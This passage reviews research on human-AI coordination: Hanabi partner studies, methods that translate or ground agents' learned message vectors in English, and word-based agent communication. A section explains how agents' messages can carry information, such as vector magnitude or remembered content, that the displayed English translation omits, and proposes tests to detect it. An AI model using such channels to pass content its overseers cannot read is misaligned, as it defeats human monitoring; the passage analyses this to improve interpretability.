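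Other-Play, which shuffles the card colours, raised the average score of separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Also training agents to predict whether their cards were playable raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play and to 22.07 with it. Practice in working out literal facts about the cards therefore helped about as much as Other-Play.

### Twenty people and two agents

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. They were told nothing about either agent, and they chose which hints to give and when. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers used each deck once with each agent, with a different person each time.

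| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with a person | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games that lost all three lives | 45% | 85% |

The Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three (p = .004). This is good evidence that people could work with the Other-Play agent more easily, but the two agents also differed in other ways, so Other-Play may not account for the whole difference in scores.

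Even with the better agent, teams lost all their lives in almost half the games. The standard rules score such games as zero, but Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points, so the average score of 15.75 overstates how well the agent and its human partners played.

The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used to start their training, but it averaged 9.15 with people. An agent can therefore cooperate well with agents trained the same way and still be a poor partner for a person.

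### The partner people preferred

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues asked what people thought of such a partner, comparing an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows handwritten rules. They expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to prefer it.

The 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one partner and three with the other. They didn't know which partner was which, and the order varied. After each game they rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" on a seven-point scale, and at the end they compared the two partners directly. Sessions lasted from 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

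The scores didn't differ significantly (p = .709). With so few people, this is weak evidence that the partners were equally effective, but there was no sign that the learned agent's teams did worse. Scores improved between the first and second sets of games, probably because people adapted to the game and to their partners.

The ratings were far more one-sided. In the final comparison, participants favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions:

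- which partner they preferred
- which they trusted more
- which they understood more
- which understood them better
- which was the better player
- which was more reliable
- which had a better understanding of the game.

Participants showed a clear preference on every question except the one about mental workload. Some found the learned agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

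Three participants expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot even though they scored higher with the learned agent. Each reached 24 points in a game with the learned agent, and their totals over three games with it were 57, 68 and 70 points, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

The difference in ratings was larger among experienced players. The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated the learned agent much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts depend on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes difficult. They also report that experience correlated significantly with higher scores for teams with SmartBot, but not for teams with the learned agent. This contrast is less convincing because the two correlations were close, at 0.25 and 0.19.

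Participants may have preferred SmartBot because it played by conventions they already knew, rather than because they prefer rules to learning. A follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), describes SmartBot as using common human conventions. The learned agent had never practised with people or studied their games. Participants might have liked a learned agent trained on those conventions just as much.

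The follow-up had 241 participants and eight agents, including one that made random moves. The final score again only weakly predicted how much people liked a partner. An agent's scores with copies of itself or with other agents were weak to moderate predictors. The researchers conclude that training should also discourage moves that look irrational to a person, such as discarding a card the agent knows it could play.

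### Where results stand now

Testing with people is slow, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to stand in for them. These proxies first learned to imitate human players from more than 100,000 two-player games. They then practised by self-play, with a penalty for drifting from the human style. The table shows how well various agents played with the proxies. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

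| Agent, paired with the human-like proxies | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with an imitation of human players | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given a description of the conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without it | 5.43 | 0 |

The Other-Play agent's median was five points above its mean, so it usually played fairly well, but many games ended at or near zero. The best agent used Off-Belief Learning, which controls how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. At level 1, the agent assumes the partner chose those moves at random, so it takes hints almost literally. At each higher level, it interprets them as if they came from an agent one level down. Conventions can then build on the literal meaning step by step, which may make them easier for others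 to follow.

Two Off-Belief agents that both take hints literally can play well together. In tests from Siu and colleagues' follow-up, level 1 agents averaged 21.3 points with copies of themselves, and level 4 agents averaged 24.2. A human partner, however, will expect such an agent to understand more than a hint's literal meaning.

Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025, in only 100 games and without any training in Hanabi. Its results are weak evidence of what newer models can do. A written description of the conventions nearly doubled its average score, but it still scored zero in at least half its games.

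The proxies scored 22.76 when they played with each other, close to the best agent's result. But they learned only from players who follow one family of published conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that the real test will be with people instead of proxies. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 participants each played two rounds with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. The researchers used the data to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems.

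Fukushima and colleagues analysed games that Eger and colleagues had recorded for a 2017 study, in which 228 people played with three hand-coded agents. One agent, called Full, treats each hint as an instruction to play or discard a card. Based on the hints' literal content alone, 32.3 per cent of the cards Full played would be expected to fail, but only 15.4 per cent did. The hints evidently carried extra meaning, and an agent could benefit from it by using a simple rule to interpret them.

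The other two agents, Intentional and Outer, almost never played a card unless they were certain of it. Intentional's teams still had the highest average score, 12.1 under the standard rules. Its strength was in giving hints, since it chose each one to prompt a particular action from the person. Outer chose its hints mainly to supply missing information, and its teams averaged only 2.9. People who played a card right after one of Outer's hints failed 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for Intentional.

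People also seem to have carried conventions over to partners that didn't share them. In games between people, plays of cards that no hint had pointed to failed 22.3 per cent of the time, far less than the 68.5 per cent predicted from the literal evidence. With the handwritten agents, such plays failed 84.3 per cent of the time, more than the predicted 72.2 per cent.

### Three reasons a true hint can fail

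If the agent in the blue example plays its green 4, it is following a convention the person doesn't know. The agent's conventions are fixed, so a person could in principle learn them or read them in a list. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Siu and colleagues told participants about the agents' conventions beforehand, so their results don't show how much a one-page guide would have helped.

An agent with no private code can still misjudge why a person gives a hint. If it assumed that people choose hints at random, it would see a 75 per cent risk in playing the blue card and keep it, wasting the person's hint token. A list of codes wouldn't help because the agent has none. It needs better expectations about people, drawn from their games or from rules like Full's. Siu and colleagues point out a similar problem with Other-Play, which prepares agents for partners trained the same way, while human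 players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards.

Language models can make this mistake too, although they have read a great deal of human writing. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) shows a hand played entirely by language models in a smaller version of Hanabi, with three colours, three ranks and a single life. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to get its partner, GPT 5.2, to play a red 1. The hint also pointed to a yellow 1, which was useless because a yellow 1 was already on the table. The two models interpreted the hint in sensible but different ways. GPT 5.2 had received a "1" hint about the yellow card earlier, so Gemini reasoned that repeating the hint would draw attention to the red one. GPT 5.2 treated both cards as playable, chose the one with the older hint, and lost the team's only life.

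A person who has seen several hints go to waste may lose trust in the agent and discard cards instead of giving hints, even on turns when the agent would have responded correctly. The participants who gave up on the learned agent suggest that this happens, but Siu and colleagues did not measure how much it affected the score. Lost trust can't explain Other-Play's low average with the human-like proxies, because a program doesn't get frustrated. To measure the effect in people, researchers could count how often participants give hints as the games go on, then have a program take over and continue hinting by the same conventions. If the agent's results recovered, the person's loss of trust would have been part of the problem.

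## Translating between agents' message vectors and English

In Hanabi, people and agents share a list of messages from the start. Agents that invent their own code share no such list with people, particularly when each message is a vector of real numbers. A designer can add a translator to the channel so that the person reads and writes English while the agents exchange vectors. The designer then has to decide when a phrase and a vector mean the same thing, without help from anyone who knows both languages.

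### Phrases that lead to the same belief

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, called the agents' vectors "neuralese" and matched them to English through the listener's beliefs. A phrase is a good translation of a vector if a listener who received either one would come to the same belief about what the sender sees. Let $x_a$ be what the sender sees, $x_b$ what the listener sees and $z$ the message. By Bayes' rule, the listener should believe

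$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x'} p(z \mid x')\,p(x', x_b)}.$$

The mismatch between a message $z$ and a candidate translation $z'$ is the average divergence between the two beliefs,

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{x_a} \beta(z, x_b) \log \frac{\beta(z, x_b)}{\beta(z', x_b)}\right],$$

where the average runs over situations in which both messages are likely. It is zero if the beliefs always agree. The translator picks the candidate with the smallest mismatch, and the same rule works from English to vectors.

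Take the two hunters again. One of them sends a certain vector with probability 0.8 when the deer is in either northern quarter of the grid and 0.2 when it is in either southern quarter. If all four quarters are equally likely and the listener has seen nothing useful, the listener's belief is 0.4 for each northern quarter and 0.1 for each southern one. Suppose people playing the same game use three phrases:

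| Phrase | How often people say it (NW, NE, SW, SE) | Resulting belief | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "north" | 36%, 36%, 4%, 4% | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.04 |
| "found it" | 46% in every quarter | 0.25 for each | 0.19 |
| "west" | 18%, 2%, 18%, 2% | 0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.70 |

The translator chooses "north". A more conventional method would choose the phrase people use most often in the situations where the agent sends this vector. It would choose "found it" (46 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for "north"), even though that phrase doesn't indicate where the deer is.

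A translation that gives the listener a true belief may still lead to the wrong action. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, one language has a word for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. The researchers chose accuracy because they wanted people to understand the agents, but someone giving instructions might prefer the translation that leads to the right action.

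They also proved a limit on how much reward this choice can lose. In one-step games with rewards between 0 and 1, a mismatch of $D$ lowers the expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$, provided the listener always takes the best action given its belief. The guarantee is weak unless the translation is very close. It allows a loss of 0.30 for "north" in the example, and a loss of the entire reward once the mismatch reaches 0.5.

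### Easier to read than to write

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In two of them, a listener picks one of two colours or one of two birds. In the third, a driving game, two cars that cannot see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. For the driving game they recorded 382 games between pairs of online workers, who could write one to three words at a time and exchanged about five messages per game.

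No person played live with an agent. For messages from an agent to a person, the researchers simulated the listener with a simple model fitted to the human data. The model agreed with real people's judgements 77 to 83 per cent of the time. The table combines *Translating Neuralese*'s scores for the three games. In each case the listener had to tell which of two situations the sender was in, so guessing would be right half the time.

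| Sender and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, no translation | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Person to simulated person, no translation | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Agent to simulated person, translated | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Person to agent, translated | 73% | 60% | 61% |

Instructing an agent requires translating English into the agent's code, which is the direction shown in the last row. For colours and birds, this worked much less well than translating out of the code. With the same bird phrases, a simulated person scored 77 per cent and an agent only 60, so most of the loss came from the translation or from how the agent responded to it.

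The researchers also paired agents with recordings of human drivers. A program replayed one person's moves and messages unchanged, whatever the agent did, and the agent received the messages in translation. These pairs finished the task 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent with randomly chosen translations. The test set had only 100 human games, so that gap could easily be due to chance. Either the translations were poor or the agents seldom needed to know what the other driver had said.

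### Training the code to fit English

Andreas and colleagues left the agents' code unchanged and looked for English that matched it. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) introduces LangGround, a system that changes the training so that the code resembles English from the beginning. (This is Huao Li's team, not the Li team that used four-bit messages.)

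They used two tasks. In a version of Predator-Prey, three predators on a five-by-five grid must all reach a stationary prey within 20 steps. Predators see either one cell in every direction or only the cell they stand on. In the second task, a search-and-rescue game, three specialists look for five bombs in five rooms. Each bomb needs wire cutters of particular colours in the right order, and each specialist carries only two of the three colours, so they have to ask each other for help.

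Li and colleagues first had three copies of GPT-4, in a version from early 2024, play both tasks through a text interface that described what each player could see. The prompts explained the rules but not how to coordinate or what to write. At each step the researchers stored what a player saw and did and the message it sent. This gave them 2,550 examples for the bomb task and 1,893 and 2,493 for the two versions of Predator-Prey. An embedding model from OpenAI then turned each message into a vector of 256 numbers, the same size as the trained agents' messages.

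The reinforcement learning agents trained next. Whenever agent $i$ was in a stored situation $o$ and took the stored action $a$, the program looked up the embedding $D(o, a)$ of the sentence GPT-4 had written there. An extra loss pulled the agent's own message $c$ towards it:

$$L_{\text{sup}} = \sum_t \sum_i \Big[1 - \cos\big(c_t^i,\, D(o_t^i, a_t^i)\big)\Big].$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The full loss adds this term to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss:

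$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{sup}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much matching the English counts relative to earning reward. Suppose a change in the network would lower the reinforcement learning loss by 0.3 but make the messages match their sentences less closely, raising $L_{\text{sup}}$ by 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss falls by 0.2, so training favours the change. With $\lambda = 10$, the total rises by 0.7, so training discourages it. Li and colleagues used 1 for Predator-Prey and 10 for the bomb task. The agents failed to learn the task when the weight was too high, and their messages no longer matched the English when it was too low.

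With these settings, the English did not reduce the agents' performance. Over three training runs, LangGround did about as well as the best other methods in Predator-Prey and finished the bomb task in fewer steps than any of them. The researchers suggest that the sentences also taught the agents how to play, because the sentences came from competent players and the agents received them only when they acted as GPT-4 had.

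### One sentence in, one vector out

Say a person takes the place of one predator and types "Prey at (3,1)". The sentence reaches the other two as follows:

1. OpenAI's embedding model turns the sentence into 256 numbers.
2. The interface puts this vector on the channel as if an agent had sent it.
3. At the next step, each agent receives the average of the team's vectors. If all three players sent something, the person's sentence makes up a third of it.
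4. The agent's memory network combines the average with what the agent sees, and the policy picks a move.

No step checks whether the sentence resembles anything from the training. "Bottom left, hurry!" would also become 256 numbers, and the agents would respond to them in some way. As with the human captions in the photograph game, a sensible response depends on the new vector being close to those the agents encountered in training.

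To translate an agent's vector into English, a program compares it with the embedding of every stored sentence and displays the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. For example, when a predator stood at (0,3) and could not see the prey, the closest sentence was "moving down from (0, 3)". The agents never compose English, so a person can only read sentences that GPT-4 wrote while playing.

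The lookup can also return the wrong sentence, and the similarity score may not reveal the error. Li and colleagues trained some agents on games in which the prey never appeared in four of the cells, then tested them with the prey in those cells. They print one example message for each cell, and three of the four give the right location. The example for prey at (1,1) reads "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture". Messages about that cell had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the reference sentences, the same as messages about (1,3), where the example was correct.

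This makes the overall scores hard to interpret. The cosines ranged from 0.79 to 0.82 across the three settings. Li and colleagues list these as gains over agents without language training, which they expect to score at chance level. They also report BLEU, a measure of how many words and word sequences two texts share, which ranged from 0.42 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. But "prey at (1,0)" and "prey at (1,1)" share nearly all their words and differ only in the location, which a hunter needs. Counting how often the displayed sentence gives the right location, room or colour would better show whether a person could rely on it.

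Li and colleagues argue that the agents did not simply memorise which sentence goes with which situation, but their results on a ten-by-ten grid only partly support this. When 75 per cent of the situations had example sentences in training, messages in the remaining situations had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with the right sentence. This fell to 0.30 at 50 per cent coverage and 0.19 at 25 per cent. An agent can fill small gaps between familiar situations, but people can't rely on its messages being readable in parts of the task where nobody collected examples.

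### A language model in the person's seat

Li and colleagues had language models emulate people in these experiments, with no human participants, citing limits of time and resources. They put one GPT-4 agent in a team with two trained agents that had never played with it. The GPT-4 agent chose a move and wrote a message in every round. The table shows the average number of steps over 24 games, where lower is better.

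| Team | Prey, sees one cell around | Prey, sees own cell only | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Two LangGround agents and GPT-4 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two aeComm agents and GPT-4 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two agents without a channel and GPT-4 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

The aeComm agents, from a 2021 method, learn a code based on their observations and unconnected to English, so GPT-4 could not understand their messages. Comparing them with LangGround is the best test of whether the connection to English helped. LangGround was ahead by about two steps in Predator-Prey and behind by three in the bomb task. Scores varied so much from game to game that none of these gaps exceeds about one and a half standard errors. LangGround's advantage over agents with no channel is clearer, except in the easier version of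 Predator-Prey.

The GPT-4 teammate was a very convenient stand-in for a person, because Li and colleagues had used the same version of GPT-4 to write the training sentences. The agents had never played with it, but they had learned their code from its style of writing. Its messages kept to that style, with coordinates in brackets, whereas a person might get tired, forget to write, or type "it's down here somewhere". A test with people, or at least with a different language model and deliberately varied phrasing, would show how much of the result depends on the shared style.

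### Fewer bits

A vector of 256 numbers is a large message. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, replaced it with a string of discrete symbols that takes 32 bits. Their system, GLC, trains with four goals at once:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda_A L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_R L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_C L_{\text{contra}}.$$

The policy loss rewards good play. The alignment loss uses a small network $\phi$ to convert the symbols into 256 numbers and pulls these towards the embedding of a GPT-4 sentence, as in LangGround. The reconstruction loss requires that another network can recover the sender's encoded view from the symbols. The contrastive loss pulls together messages that different teammates send within five steps of each other and pushes apart messages from different games, so that the whole team uses one code.

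Du and colleagues measured how many steps agents took to complete the same tasks. IC3Net is similar in design to LangGround without the language loss, and VQ-VIB is the codebook method that Tucker and colleagues introduced in 2022.

| System | Bits per message | Prey, sees one cell around | Prey, sees own cell only | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 32 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
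| IC3Net | 8,192 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 20.4 |
| aeComm | 24 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| VQ-VIB | 58 | 7.2 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| No channel | 0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 |

GLC's messages were also slightly closer to the reference sentences, with cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.87. The LangGround figures in that comparison match the published ones, except that the two versions of Predator-Prey are swapped, so Du and colleagues probably copied them rather than measuring them again.

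Here too, a language model took the person's place. Teams of two GLC agents and one GPT-4 agent needed 7.9, 14.2 and 18.7 steps, somewhat fewer than the mixed LangGround teams, though results again varied a lot between games. It is unclear how GPT-4's sentences were converted into the agents' code. Du and colleagues write that they embedded the sentences as vectors for the agents to interpret, but GLC agents train on discrete symbols, and the design described has no step that turns a sentence vector into symbols. A designer could add one by searching the symbol strings used in training for the string that $\phi$ maps closest to the sentence's vector.

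### Do the three goals conflict?

Du and colleagues motivate GLC by claiming a "fundamental trilemma" among task performance, communication efficiency and human interpretability. The claim is plausible because the shortest code that solves a task drops every distinction that doesn't affect the reward, while an English description includes many of them, such as which cell an agent has just left.

Their own experiments mostly point the other way. They removed one part of GLC at a time and tested the result in Predator-Prey with predators that see only their own cell:

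| Version | Steps | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Full GLC | 9.13 | 0.65 |
| No language alignment | 10.87 | 0.04 |
| Continuous messages in place of symbols | 11.02 | 0.56 |
| No contrastive loss | 11.26 | 0.53 |

Removing readable English made the team take almost two steps longer, which is evidence against a trade-off between readability and performance. Replacing the compact symbols with continuous vectors made the messages less readable and the team slower, so the three goals supported each other in this test. The comparison between LangGround and IC3Net, 10.8 steps against 15.0 in the same game, also suggests that language training can help. Li and colleagues' explanation, that the sentences came from competent players and carried hints about how to play, would account for both results. Repeating the test with sentences that describe the scene but come from bad players would separate the value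 of English from the value of the hints.

Some results suggest that the goals conflict when designers push one hard. Doubling the alignment weight from 0.5 to 1 lengthened the same game from 9.62 to 10.21 steps, and LangGround failed altogether when its weight was too high. But GLC's average for this game ranges from 7.6 to 9.6 steps across the paper's comparisons, partly because the settings differ, so a change of about half a step is weak evidence.

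The efficiency results are weak evidence about the trilemma, because Du and colleagues compute total bits by multiplying the number of steps in a game by a fixed message size. They report that a gradual change in the weights cut communication from 307.8 to 278.7 bits, but this was because the games were shorter, and each message still took 32 bits. By this measure aeComm is more efficient than GLC, using 130 bits per game in the easier Predator-Prey compared with GLC's 144. If VQ-VIB used a vocabulary of 58 tokens, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, each of its messages would fit in six bits, not 58.

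### What the English leaves out

Even a correct translation can leave out information, and Andreas and colleagues' driving results give a rough idea of how much. An agent reading the original vectors could tell which of two situations another driver was in 85 per cent of the time, while the simulated person reading the English translations managed 57 per cent. Part of this gap came from the simulated person's limitations, since it reached only 77 per cent with messages that people had written.

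In LangGround, a message vector can carry much more information than its English translation. The largest collection has 2,550 sentences, so a translation can distinguish at most 2,550 cases, or about 11 bits, while the vector has 8,192 bits. The agents surely use only a fraction of these, but several features of the training let them put more information in the vector than the translation captures.

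Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. An agent could send a short vector for "moving to Room 5" when it is only exploring, and a longer one in the same direction when it has found a bomb there. Both would have the same cosine with the sentence's vector, so both would be translated into the same English. But they would affect the receivers differently, because the longer vector shifts the team's average further.

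The match in direction is also loose. A cosine of 0.82 is an angle of about 35 degrees, so about a third of the vector's squared length ($1 - 0.82^2 \approx 0.33$) lies in directions that the sentence doesn't account for. That part may be noise or something useful to teammates.

The most likely source of extra content is the agent's memory. LangGround computes each message from the policy's internal state, which holds information from earlier steps, but it looks up the English sentence using only the current view and action. Suppose a specialist inspects a bomb in Room 3, sees that it needs the red cutter and then the green one, and leaves for Room 5. The stored sentence might be "I am moving to Room 5", while the internal state may still contain "red, then green". The reward encourages the agent to include that sequence in its message if it helps a teammate who has the right cutters. A person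 reading only the English would not learn the colours.

Li and colleagues did not look for such content. A test could let a trained team play as usual, but replace every message with the embedding of its nearest stored sentence before it arrives. If the team did just as well, the English would contain everything the receivers needed. If it did worse, either the missing part mattered or the altered vectors confused the receivers. Replacing the removed part with random numbers of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. A second test would swap two messages with the same English translation and see whether the receivers' moves changed.

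GLC closes some of these gaps, since a string of symbols has no magnitude to vary, but it introduces another. The alignment loss applies to the output of $\phi$, while the receiving agents read the symbols through a different network. So $\phi$ can learn to ignore information in the symbols that the sentence doesn't mention, and the receivers can still use it. The reconstruction loss encourages the symbols to carry such information, because it favors symbols that preserve the sender's whole encoded view, including anything GPT-4 would have left out.

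Missing content is a problem when sending messages as well as when reading them. If trained agents rely on details that no English sentence expresses, a person's messages will lack those details, and the agents will respond less well to the person than to each other. The mixed teams' slower times fit this explanation, but they could also be due to GPT-4 moving differently from the partners the agents had trained with.

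## Inserting direction words and measuring the response

A designer can avoid translation by training the agents to send words. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents such a system, LAMARL, which Toquebiau, Jun and two colleagues built in 2025. Its agents send words from a vocabulary of as few as six words, instead of vectors that resemble English sentences, as LangGround's agents do. A person can therefore send "Prey North" over the channel, and the agents receive exactly what a trained teammate would have sent.

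Toquebiau and colleagues inserted four direction words into the channel by hand and measured how the agents' choice of moves changed. The experiment had no human participants, and nobody chose a word in response to what the agents were doing.

### A language of six words

The main task is another version of Predator-Prey. Four predators search an 18-by-18 grid for two prey and have to work together to catch them. Each predator knows its own position and sees a five-by-five area around itself. Catching a prey earns a large reward, and every step subtracts one point.

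The language examples come from an oracle, a function that uses handwritten rules to turn any view into a description. Its vocabulary for this task is "Prey", "North", "South", "East", "West" and "Center". If a predator sees a prey near the top right of the grid, the oracle produces "Prey North East". The location words apparently refer to parts of the grid, since directions relative to the predator would mean little to a teammate elsewhere. The oracle leaves out details irrelevant to the hunt. For a foraging task, the researchers added colours because a gem's colour shows whether one, two or three agents have to collect it.

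After training, the agents write their own messages. One step runs like this:

1. A network encodes the agent's view and combines it with a memory of earlier steps.
2. A second network condenses the result into 16 numbers, and a decoder turns these into words.
3. Every agent receives the words of the whole team, one message after another.
4. A language encoder turns the words into a vector, and another memory network combines it with what arrived earlier.
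5. The policy chooses a move from the encoded view and the encoded messages.

A person's words would enter at the third step.

The agents learn the language from two extra losses. The captioning loss trains the decoder to produce the oracle's description $t_0, \dots, t_K$ of the agent's view $o$, one word at a time:

$$L_{\text{capt}} = -\sum_k \log \hat p(t_k \mid o, t_0, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

Suppose the right description is "Prey North", and the decoder gives "Prey" a probability of 0.9 and then "North" a probability of 0.6. The loss is $-\log 0.9 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.62$. If training raises the second probability to 0.9 as well, the loss falls to 0.21.

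The contrastive loss trains the language encoder, which has to make sense of incoming words. It comes from CLIP, a 2021 system that matches pictures with captions. A separate encoder, used only in training, turns the whole team's observations into a vector. Training raises the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector for the matching descriptions, and lowers it for descriptions taken from other moments. (As the formula stands, two moments with identical descriptions count as a mismatch, which must happen often with six words.)

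The program adds these losses to the ordinary reinforcement learning losses. Before each round of training, it divides every loss by its value in the previous round, so each starts at about 1. The designer then doesn't have to find a good weight for the language by hand, as they would with LangGround.

Only the reward teaches an agent how to act on a message, such as where to go when it receives "Prey North". Of the two language losses, the captioning loss teaches it what to send, and the contrastive loss teaches it which situations a message describes.

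### Better scores, and several reasons for them

Toquebiau and colleagues compared LAMARL with agents that had no channel and with three kinds of agents that send continuous vectors. The first kind learned its code from reward alone. The second was also trained to send messages from which a network could reconstruct the sender's view. The third imitated LangGround by training each message to be close to a vector for the oracle's description, but its messages had four numbers instead of 256, and it used the oracle's short phrases instead of GPT-4's sentences.

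They trained each system seven times on each of five tasks:

- the hunt described above
- foraging for coloured gems
- a placement game, in which two agents each have to stand on a landmark of the same colour
- a reference game in continuous space, in which each agent has to reach a landmark that only its partner can identify
- a hunt in continuous space, with two predators and one prey.

LAMARL reached the highest final performance on all five tasks and learned fastest on three. The agents without a channel did worst. The LangGround-style agents usually came second, but in the placement game they did about as badly as the agents without a channel. In that game, the agents using the plain learned code came close to LAMARL.

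LAMARL's messages were also short, averaging 1.19 tokens. "Prey North" has two tokens, so many messages must have been shorter, and most of those were probably empty because a predator that sees no prey has nothing to describe. Choosing one of six to eleven words takes about three bits, so an average message carried three or four bits. The learned codes used two or four decimal numbers, which take up 64 or 128 bits in the usual format, although the agents may have needed only a fraction of that precision.

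The comparison with the two codes that received no language examples is slightly unfair. The researchers wrote the oracle's rules knowing what each task required, so LAMARL started with expert advice on what to mention. The LangGround-style agents received the same advice, which makes them the better comparison, but their messages imitated words using only four numbers. Words worked better than this imitation, though one with more numbers might have done better.

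The researchers also removed parts of LAMARL to find out where its advantage came from. They did this only on the 18-by-18 hunt.

| Version | Trained on the language | What the channel carries |
|---|---|---|
| LAMARL | Yes | The agent's own words |
| Lang+Oracle | Yes | The oracle's words |
| Lang+No Comm | Yes | Nothing |
| No Lang+Oracle | No | The oracle's words |
| Observations | No | Raw views |
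| No Comm | No | Nothing |

LAMARL did about as well as Lang+Oracle, so the agents' own descriptions were nearly as useful as perfect ones. All the other versions did worse. Agents that sent raw views did worse than any version that sent words, even though a raw view contains all the information in the words and more. The researchers suggest that uncompressed views are harder to learn from.

Lang+No Comm did better than No Comm, so learning to describe the scene helped agents even when they couldn't send the descriptions. Part of LAMARL's lead over the learned codes may therefore be unrelated to communication. Training on captions helps the network learn which features of its view matter, much as Toquebiau and colleagues intended.

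Comparing LAMARL with Lang+No Comm controls for that benefit, since both learned the language. LAMARL's better score suggests that the agents used the messages. But Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a channel adds network capacity, which can help agents learn even if they don't communicate through it. A higher score can't rule this out, and it doesn't show which words influence which moves.

Toquebiau and colleagues also plotted the network vectors from which the decoder produces words, colouring each point by the oracle's description. In every run they examined, the points formed separate groups arranged like a compass, with "Prey South East" between "Prey South" and "Prey East". The silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are compact and well separated, was 0.59 for LAMARL and 0.06 for the LangGround-style agents. This is evidence only about sending messages, and it is not very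 surprising, because the decoder has to distinguish these descriptions to produce them.

### Strangers who know the same words

To simulate a person joining a team they haven't trained with, the researchers built teams from agents that had trained in separate runs. AAAA is a team whose four members trained together, AAAB has one member from a different run, and ABCD has four members from four different runs. They also tested AABB and AABC. Each team played 25,000 episodes of the hunt from the same starting positions.

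LAMARL had the highest success rate in every combination, and its rate fell only moderately as the teams became more mixed. The rate fell clearly for agents using any of the three kinds of learned code. The LangGround-style agents lost about as much as those with a plain learned code, so pulling messages towards a common set of vectors did not make them work across teams. The rate fell only slightly for agents without a channel.

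With so many episodes, each success rate is precise to within a fraction of a percentage point. But the agents came from at most seven training runs per method, and a different selection could change the gaps.

The researchers say a mixed team may do worse because its members don't understand each other's messages or because they have learned different habits of working together. In LAMARL each agent has its own network, so the members of a team can specialise. If one agent in each team has learned to search the west, for example, a mixed team might have two agents that search the west and none that searches the east. The slight decline in performance among agents without a channel gives a rough idea of how much such clashes matter.

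LAMARL declined more than that, although all its agents had learned the same words from the same oracle. Perhaps agents from different teams describe a scene the same way but act differently on the description. One team may have learned that everyone should run towards a reported prey, and another that only the nearest two should. A person who knows all six words would also be unsure how a new team would act on them. Mixing Lang+Oracle agents from separate runs would help to test this explanation. Their messages are always correct and worded the same way, so any decline would have to come from how they respond and coordinate.

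### Four words in an empty grid

For the insertion test, the researchers put agents from one trained team in a grid without prey. They then placed a message on the channel that reported a prey in the north, south, east or west, and recorded the probability that the policy gave to each move. They compared these with the probabilities when no message arrived:

$$c(a) = \frac{p^{\text{message}}(a)}{p^{\text{no message}}(a)} - 1.$$

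A value of 0 means that the word did not change the probability of move $a$, a value of 1 means that the word doubled it, and −0.5 means that the word halved it.

The agents generally responded as hoped. For example, they were more likely to go north after a report of prey in the north. The effect was less clear for some words, including "Prey West". Toquebiau and colleagues explain that these particular agents already tended to choose LEFT when they received no message.

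A made-up example shows how such a habit can hide a response. Suppose an agent chooses LEFT half the time when the channel is silent. The table gives its probabilities, with the relative change $c(a)$ in brackets.

| Move | No message | "Prey West" | "Prey East" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 0.50 | 0.70 (+0.40) | 0.30 (−0.40) |
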